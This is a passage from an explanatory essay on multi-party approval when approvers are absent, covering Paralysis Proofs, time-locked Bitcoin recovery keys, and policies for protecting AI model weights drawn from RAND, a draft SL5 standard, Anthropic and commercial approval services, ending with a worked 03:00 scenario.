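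To avoid this, the paper requires a change to be "privilege-preserving", meaning that it must not let the group act without a holder who is still live. Lowering the 3-of-3 threshold after Alice disappears meets this condition because Bob and Carol must still both agree. The majority rule doesn't meet it, so the four-person group should keep its threshold at three.

If the group keeps the threshold at three, one more absence would freeze the key. Under the paper's approach, once a second holder is demonstrably absent, the two who remain are too few for the old rule, so the group may move to one that requires both. The three could also unanimously appoint a replacement before anyone else disappears. This would give the group a spare member again, and nobody would lose a say without consenting.

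### A holder who answers but won't sign

An ordinary Paralysis Proof does not help when a key holder refuses to sign, but Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to one such case, in which the holdout is a company that looks after customers' digital assets. The customer and the company each hold one key of a 2-of-2 pair, and the company's key sits in an enclave that signs when the customer gives the right password.

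If the company ignores a valid request, the customer can post the request and the encrypted password on the blockchain. The company can respond only through its enclave, which produces a response only if the password is wrong. The company therefore cannot respond to a valid request, and control passes to the customer when the challenge period ends.

This works because a program can decide whether the refusal was justified. The custodian of the company's backups may refuse because the request came at an odd hour or because his colleague sounded frightened on the phone, and no password check can confirm either reason. A rule that counted his refusal as absence would remove his judgement, which is the reason for asking him. The paper's design also leaves out this kind of judgement, so a thief with both the customer's key and the password could force a payment that a suspicious employee would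 have stopped.

### Recovery keys that wait for a year

Some existing Bitcoin wallets use a simpler fallback that requires no accusation. In Wizardsardine's Liana wallet, the owner can spend a coin with the ordinary key at any time, but a recovery key works only after the coin has gone unmoved for a period the owner chose. Blockstream offers accounts that need both the user's key and the company's until a coin has gone about a year without moving, after which the user's key alone is enough. Bitcoin's rules limit such delays to 65,535 blocks, or about 15 months.

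These wallets count the delay from when a coin last moved, whereas a Paralysis Proof starts it with an accusation. Even an owner who is still available must therefore move her coins before the delay ends, usually by paying them to herself, or the recovery key will become usable.

| | Time-locked recovery key | Paralysis Proof |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the clock | The coin's last movement | An accusation |
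| Typical delay | Months or a year | A day in the paper's test |
| What a live holder must do | Move the coin before the delay ends | Answer the accusation |
| What the owners must trust | The blockchain | The blockchain, and an enclave or smart contract |

The time lock suits an owner who wants her heirs to inherit. She can restart the clock by herself by moving her coins, so a thief who steals the recovery key gets nothing as long as she does this once a year. It also suits the Blockstream account, because the money belongs to the user and the company only helps protect it. If the company goes bankrupt, the user waits for the delay to end and recovers the money alone.

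A timeout that lowers the signing threshold works much worse among equal owners. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol use a 3-of-3 key, and any two of them can spend the money after a year without movement. Restarting the clock means moving the coins, which takes all three signatures. Bob and Carol can refuse to sign, wait out the year and take everything, even if Alice objects throughout. The arrangement is effectively a 2-of-3 rule with a year's notice. That may give Alice time to go to court, but she can't stop the clock with her own key, as she could under a Paralysis Proof. Equal owners who distrust each other therefore have a good reason to accept the added complexity of a challenge period.

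### Why a decryption key can't wait by itself

The company can't put either kind of delay directly on the recovery key to its backups. Bitcoin can enforce a delay because a payment takes effect only when the network accepts it. Decrypting a backup requires no such acceptance, so anyone with enough shares can do it immediately. A timed release for a decryption key works only if a person or machine withholds a share until the time is up.

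An enclave is a poor choice for releasing the decryption key to backups. The Paralysis Proof design could let an enclave sign without checking the blockchain because a payment signed for a private copy of the blockchain is worthless on the real one. But if Bob tricked the enclave with a private copy, the decryption key it released would still open the real backups.

The company could instead divide the recovery key 2-of-3 and leave the third share with an outside law firm. It could instruct the firm to release that share only after one custodian has been silent for three days and the firm has visited his home. A dishonest lawyer would still need one custodian's share to open the backups. A thief with one custodian's share would have to keep the other custodian silent and deceive the firm. If a custodian permanently lost his share, the firm and the other custodian could recover the key and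 divide it again among three holders.

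## Access to model weights when an approver is unavailable

A model's weights are the billions of numbers it learns in training, which determine its answers. Anyone who has a copy of them, suitable computers and knowledge of the model's design can run the model. If the weights are stolen, the developer can't switch to a new key, as the company can with its backups, and nothing it does to its own systems will make the stolen copy stop working.

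Someone who steals a model's weights also avoids paying to train it, which is most of the cost. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). RAND knew of at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

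An export, meaning any copy that leaves the protected environment, should therefore fail closed. Blocking a legitimate export usually only delays it, while a theft can't be undone, so under the B/(B + U) rule even a very small share of illegitimate requests justifies waiting. A developer is also likely to underestimate U, because much of the harm from a stolen model could fall on people outside the company.

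The rule also has to cover partial copies, because otherwise a thief could request the model in pieces. RAND warns that a model still performs decently when each weight takes up only four bits, and that a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

### What developers and institutes have published

RAND's report defines five security levels, from SL1, which should stop amateurs, to SL5, which should stop the most capable states' highest-priority operations. At SL3, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders, several people must approve each copy of the full weights. One approver must be a senior executive, such as the chief information security officer. No more than 20 people may have the ability to make copies.

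At SL4, a change to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that more people can see and block it. This delay is in addition to the approvals, unlike in a timed release, where a delay replaces a missing approval. At SL5, a lost key cannot be recovered, so whatever it protected is permanently lost.

RAND doesn't specify what should happen when an approver can't be reached. On a plain reading, the copy waits. SL5 supports this reading because it forbids staff to breach security policies even when a system is down. The executive's absence then matters more than anyone else's. If she is unreachable 5% of the time, at least 5% of copies will wait, however many other approvers the developer names. Letting either of two executives approve would cut that minimum to 0.25% if their absences are independent.

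*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's top security level into draft requirements, building on NIST's control catalogue. It acknowledges contributions from security executives at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former one at Google DeepMind, but doesn't claim that they endorse it. Each developer chooses which actions need dual authorisation, with the emphasis on sensitive models and the keys that protect them. At least one custodian with the highest clearance must take part in any operation on the weights. The draft repeats NIST's advice to consider the risk of dual authorisation when safety calls for an immediate response, but its dual-authorisation control adds no rule for an approver who doesn't answer.

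Anthropic described its control on access to model weights in a 2025 report on its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason, and get authorisation from a second party at the time of the request. Access ends automatically after a limited period. The report implies that an employee can't get access without the second party, but it doesn't directly address an absent approver. It also lists "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as future work without specifying which controls have them, so an outsider can't tell whether an approver's absence is one of the exceptions.

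None of these three sets of rules covers what staff should do when an approver doesn't respond. All three seem to leave the request waiting, which is right for an export but could be dangerous for a revocation.

Approval rules suit model weights because a developer can keep the weights on a few servers and require people to request access. They do less to protect the techniques used to build a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to those techniques and points out that employees can leak them in casual conversation, where there is no request for a second person to approve.

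### A default for each operation

The table gives one possible policy for a developer with six custodians.

| Operation | Approvals needed | If too few people answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copy weights outside the protected environment | Three | Block |
| Read the raw weights for research | Two | Block, but keep restricted interfaces open |
| Change the list of approvers | Three | Block |
| Delete a spare copy | Two | Lock the copy now, erase it after 30 days unless someone objects |
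| Revoke a person's access | One | Go ahead |
| Stop a running service | One | Go ahead |

A developer can approve a second copy of the weights at another protected site before an emergency happens. Under RAND's rules, approvers can set the number of copies in advance. Once the second copy exists, hardly any emergency requires a new export. The best argument for allowing an export while the approvers are unavailable is a disaster at the only site that holds the weights. If that site floods while the approvers are asleep, blocking the export could destroy a model that cost $100 million to train.

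Reading the raw weights is nearly as dangerous as copying them, because a researcher who can read the whole file can usually copy it. A request for read access should therefore wait until an approver is available, and so should a request to renew access that has timed out. Under a system like Anthropic's, a researcher who plans to work through the night should ask for access that lasts long enough, and do so before her approver goes to bed.

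A change to the list of approvers should stay blocked until enough of the existing approvers answer because, as with the company's vault, whoever controls the list can get an export approved. A legitimate new approver can nearly always wait. The same applies to lowering the approval threshold or changing the software that counts the votes.

Deletion is different because it doesn't leak the weights. A wrongful deletion could still destroy the results of a training run, while an unwanted copy left on a server could be stolen. The developer can reduce both risks by having the system withdraw access to the copy's decryption key at once but keep the key for 30 days. Nobody can use the copy during those 30 days, and a custodian who objects can have it restored. If nobody objects, the system then erases the copy, even if the second approver never answers. Deletion of the last remaining copy should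 be an exception and wait for every required approval.

An attacker might try to shorten the 30-day deletion delay before deleting anything. Snowflake's *Multi-party Approval*, the documentation for a service that stores companies' data, lists changes to the data-retention period among the actions that can require approval. A developer should likewise require approval for changes to its deletion delay.

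Revoking access should require only one person, for the same reasons as disabling the company's stolen account. Thiergart and colleagues want a developer's insider-threat programme to suspend access when signs of risk emerge, and they don't require a second approval for this. Restoring access is a new grant, so it should wait until two people have approved it. If a suspension lapsed when nobody confirmed it, a thief could regain access by preventing the second person from responding.

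Snowflake takes the opposite approach for administrators. Its customers can require approval for revoking administrative roles, and the service blocks deletion of any user who is an approver in an active policy. This keeps a thief with one administrator's account from removing all the others, but a compromised administrator keeps their role until a colleague approves revoking it.

With six custodians, the developer doesn't have to choose between these dangers. Any custodian may suspend one other, but suspending a second takes two people. The suspended custodian's approvals stop counting and the threshold stays at three, so the remaining five can still approve requests and the suspension doesn't make exporting the weights easier. A company with only two custodians can't do this, since suspending either would leave too few people to approve access.

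One person should also be able to stop a running service, for instance when someone appears to be using it to extract the weights. A false alarm costs the developer revenue until the service restarts. If restarting needs a second person, a lone saboteur can keep the service down for as long as that person is away. The developer should therefore let more people approve a restart than an export, since a restart doesn't release the weights. If customers such as hospitals depend on the service, a wrongful stop could do far more harm, and it may be better to let one person cut off only the suspicious traffic.

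### Research that never touches the raw weights

Researchers may object that such rules would slow them down too much. If 100 researchers each made two requests a day and waited half an hour for each, they would lose 100 hours a day, the working time of about twelve people. Approvers facing 200 requests a day would soon stop reading them. RAND's experts disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people authorised to use them fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

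Most research doesn't require anyone to read the weights. RAND describes interfaces that let people work with a model without receiving a copy of it. A researcher can send in text and get the model's output back. She can also fine-tune the model, or train it further, by exchanging the intermediate numbers that training needs while the weights stay on the server. Approvers examine the interface when engineers build or change it, so they don't have to examine each experiment. If an approver is away, changes to the interface wait, but experiments continue.

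Another of RAND's arrangements lets researchers run any code on the weights but limits how much data can come out. RAND suggests keeping total output below about 1% of the weights' size per year, and separately suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month for each researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts. For a one-terabyte model, these figures conflict, because 1% is 10 gigabytes a year but 50 researchers using their full quotas would take out 600. A developer should enforce the overall limit as well as the individual ones, because colluding insiders, or a thief with many stolen accounts, could exceed the overall limit while staying within every individual quota.

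These interfaces solve only part of the problem. RAND acknowledges that many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally), require full access to the weights. Someone would have to rewrite those tools or use them on an isolated network. Thiergart and colleagues would prohibit interactive coding in areas that hold sensitive weights and require all code to be tested and signed before it is used there, though they would allow faster experimentation elsewhere on the protected network. They also warn that their limits on moving data between sites may make training one model across several sites infeasible.

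Anthropic called its limits on outbound data "preliminary" when it announced the ASL-3 safeguards, and expected to lower them over time until a thief would have great difficulty removing the weights undetected. Until the limits are that low, a developer has to rely more on its approvers and will lose more working time when they are absent. This particularly affects interpretability researchers, though they can usually reschedule an experiment.

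### Where silence becomes a decision

In commercial approval services, a request starts as pending. It becomes approved when enough approvers agree, rejected when someone refuses, or expired when the time runs out. An unanswered request stays pending until the time limit, when the service must either allow or block the requested action. The services described here all block it.

AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* treats an expired request as a rejection, whereas Snowflake records "expired" and "rejected" separately. Separate records are better for security because a rejection means somebody read the request and disliked it, while silence from several approvers could be the first sign of an attack on the login system. AWS does record each approver's response and when it came, so an investigator can tell whether a request was rejected or expired, but only by opening its details.

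A request with a short time limit can expire simply because an approver takes a normal amount of time to answer. *ADR-013*, a design record from pact, an open-source project for managing computer clusters, sets a default limit of 30 minutes so that nobody approves a stale request days later. If an approver's response times are exponentially distributed with an average of an hour, 61% of legitimate requests that need only her approval will expire under that limit before she answers. Snowflake's default is three days, and customers can choose anything from one to 14 days. AWS's 24-hour limit is sensible for a weight export because it includes waking hours in every time zone.

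The services also differ in what happens after approval. AWS's *How Multi-party approval works* explains that the operation runs automatically as soon as the last required approval arrives, if the requester still has permission to perform it. That could be 23 hours after the request, when the requester may no longer want the copy or be watching. Snowflake makes the requester repeat the exact command within three days, or the request expires. Software from North Pole Security also requires an identical second request, and carries it out only once. Repeating the command is better for exports, because it makes someone confirm that the copy is still needed.

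Customers can choose how many approvals to require. Snowflake's default is two and its maximum is 20, while AWS limits the whole team of approvers to 20. By default, Snowflake counts the requester's own approval if she is a listed approver, so under a two-approval rule she needs only one colleague. If an administrator sets the minimum to one, she can approve her own request alone, which is why Snowflake recommends at least two. Pact and North Pole Security don't let people approve their own requests.

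A custodian's approval of their own request to export model weights shouldn't count. Suppose exports need three approvals from a group of six custodians, and a thief controls one custodian's account and has a 1% chance of having compromised each of the other five, independently. If the stolen account's approval counts, he needs two of the other five and succeeds 0.098% of the time. If it doesn't, he needs three and succeeds 0.001% of the time. The stricter rule makes the theft about a hundred times less likely, while an honest custodian needs approval from one more colleague.

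### When nobody can approve anything

Approval services also need a fallback for when approvers are locked out or all unavailable. Snowflake's support staff can intervene after a formal support ticket, for example if every approver is unavailable or a badly written policy has locked out the legitimate administrators. Infisical, which makes access-management software, lets customers name people who may approve their own requests in an emergency. AWS describes a separate recovery account from which a company can ask its approval team for access to backups when its main systems are compromised.

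AWS's arrangement still needs the approvers, but the other two let someone act without them. Bypassing the approvers may be reasonable for a company locked out of its own data, but if the same procedure allowed an export of weights, a thief could deceive a support agent instead of three custodians. A developer should ask its vendor what checks the support staff make and whether the emergency procedure can exclude exports.

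An emergency procedure can also depend on the system that has failed. Pact stores approvals in a log that several machines must agree to update, and when too few of them can communicate, it denies requests instead of holding them for later. The design record says operators should then use an emergency mode, but it also lists starting that mode among the operations that need two people's approval. Unless another part of the design makes an exception, the operators would need an approval that the system can't record.

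RAND's SL5 avoids these problems by allowing no recovery, and a comparison of expected losses can support this for weights. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the developer loses its keys and has to spend $100 million retraining the model, for an expected loss of $1 million. If a theft would cost $10 billion, a recovery route does more harm than good once it adds more than 1 in 10,000 to the chance of theft. A support desk could easily add more than that. A recovery route would be easier to justify for a less dangerous model, or for one that the developer could not train again.

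### Six custodians and a request at 03:00

Suppose the six custodians are split evenly between San Francisco, London and Singapore. An export needs three approvals, so they must come from at least two cities. At 03:00 in London in winter, it is 19:00 the previous evening in San Francisco and 11:00 in Singapore, so four of the six should be awake. If each sleeping custodian is unreachable 14% of the time and each of the others 0.5% of the time, independently, the chance that fewer than three are available is about three in a million.

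If the identity provider goes down, none of the custodians can log in, whatever their time zones. Even if this common-cause outage occurred only 0.1% of the time, it would block requests over 300 times as often as the custodians' separate absences.

An engineer in London, who logged in before the outage, asks to copy the weights to a new data centre where training is due to start at 06:00. None of the custodians in Singapore and San Francisco can log in to vote, even those at their desks. AWS's service also requires an emailed code with each vote. If the company uses a similar service and its email depends on the same login, the custodians can't get the code either.

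One of the Singapore custodians phones the data centre to say she approves. The technician who answers should not act on the call, because he can't verify who is calling and the only check on the export would be his judgement of the caller's voice. The request stays pending. The identity provider recovers at 07:00, and by 07:30 two custodians in Singapore and one in London have approved.

The new data centre has stood idle for an hour and a half. At $50,000 an hour, blocking the export has cost $75,000. If a theft would cost $1 billion, allowing the export would have been better only if fewer than about 1 in 13,000 such requests were illegitimate. The developer can't assume illegitimate requests are that rare when a thief may have caused the outage.

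Suppose that at 03:20 the Singapore custodian gets an alarm on her phone because the engineer's account is sending out far more data than usual. She decides to revoke its access. The policy requires only one person for this, so it doesn't matter that her colleagues can't vote. But she would normally disable the account through the identity provider, which is down. Even if it were working, disabling the account might not end a session that was already open.

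A one-person rule is therefore not enough. The custodian also needs a command on the weight server that works without the identity provider, such as one that accepts a hardware key registered with the server in advance. The command should only be able to remove access, so that someone who steals the key can interrupt work but can't read anything. The custodian uses the command, and at 03:22 the server closes the engineer's session and refuses to open another.

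If she had waited until 07:30 for a second approval, the developer could have lost the model. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection can carry a one-terabyte file in about 13 minutes. If the server had limited output to 400 kilobytes an hour, an example RAND gives, only about 1.7 megabytes would have left in the same four hours. Such a limit also gives a developer time to find a missing approver, though the custodian has no reason to wait when she can act alone.

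If the alarm was false, the engineer has lost a few hours' work, and two custodians can restore her access after 07:00. If it was real, the pending export request probably also came from the thief, and three custodians who haven't heard about the alarm might approve it at 07:30. In a service that works like AWS's, the export still won't run, because the system checks the requester's permission again and the account no longer has it.

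The developer should rehearse both requests with the identity provider disconnected. If it only runs a test approval like the one AWS offers while logins are working, it won't discover that the revocation command also depends on logins.
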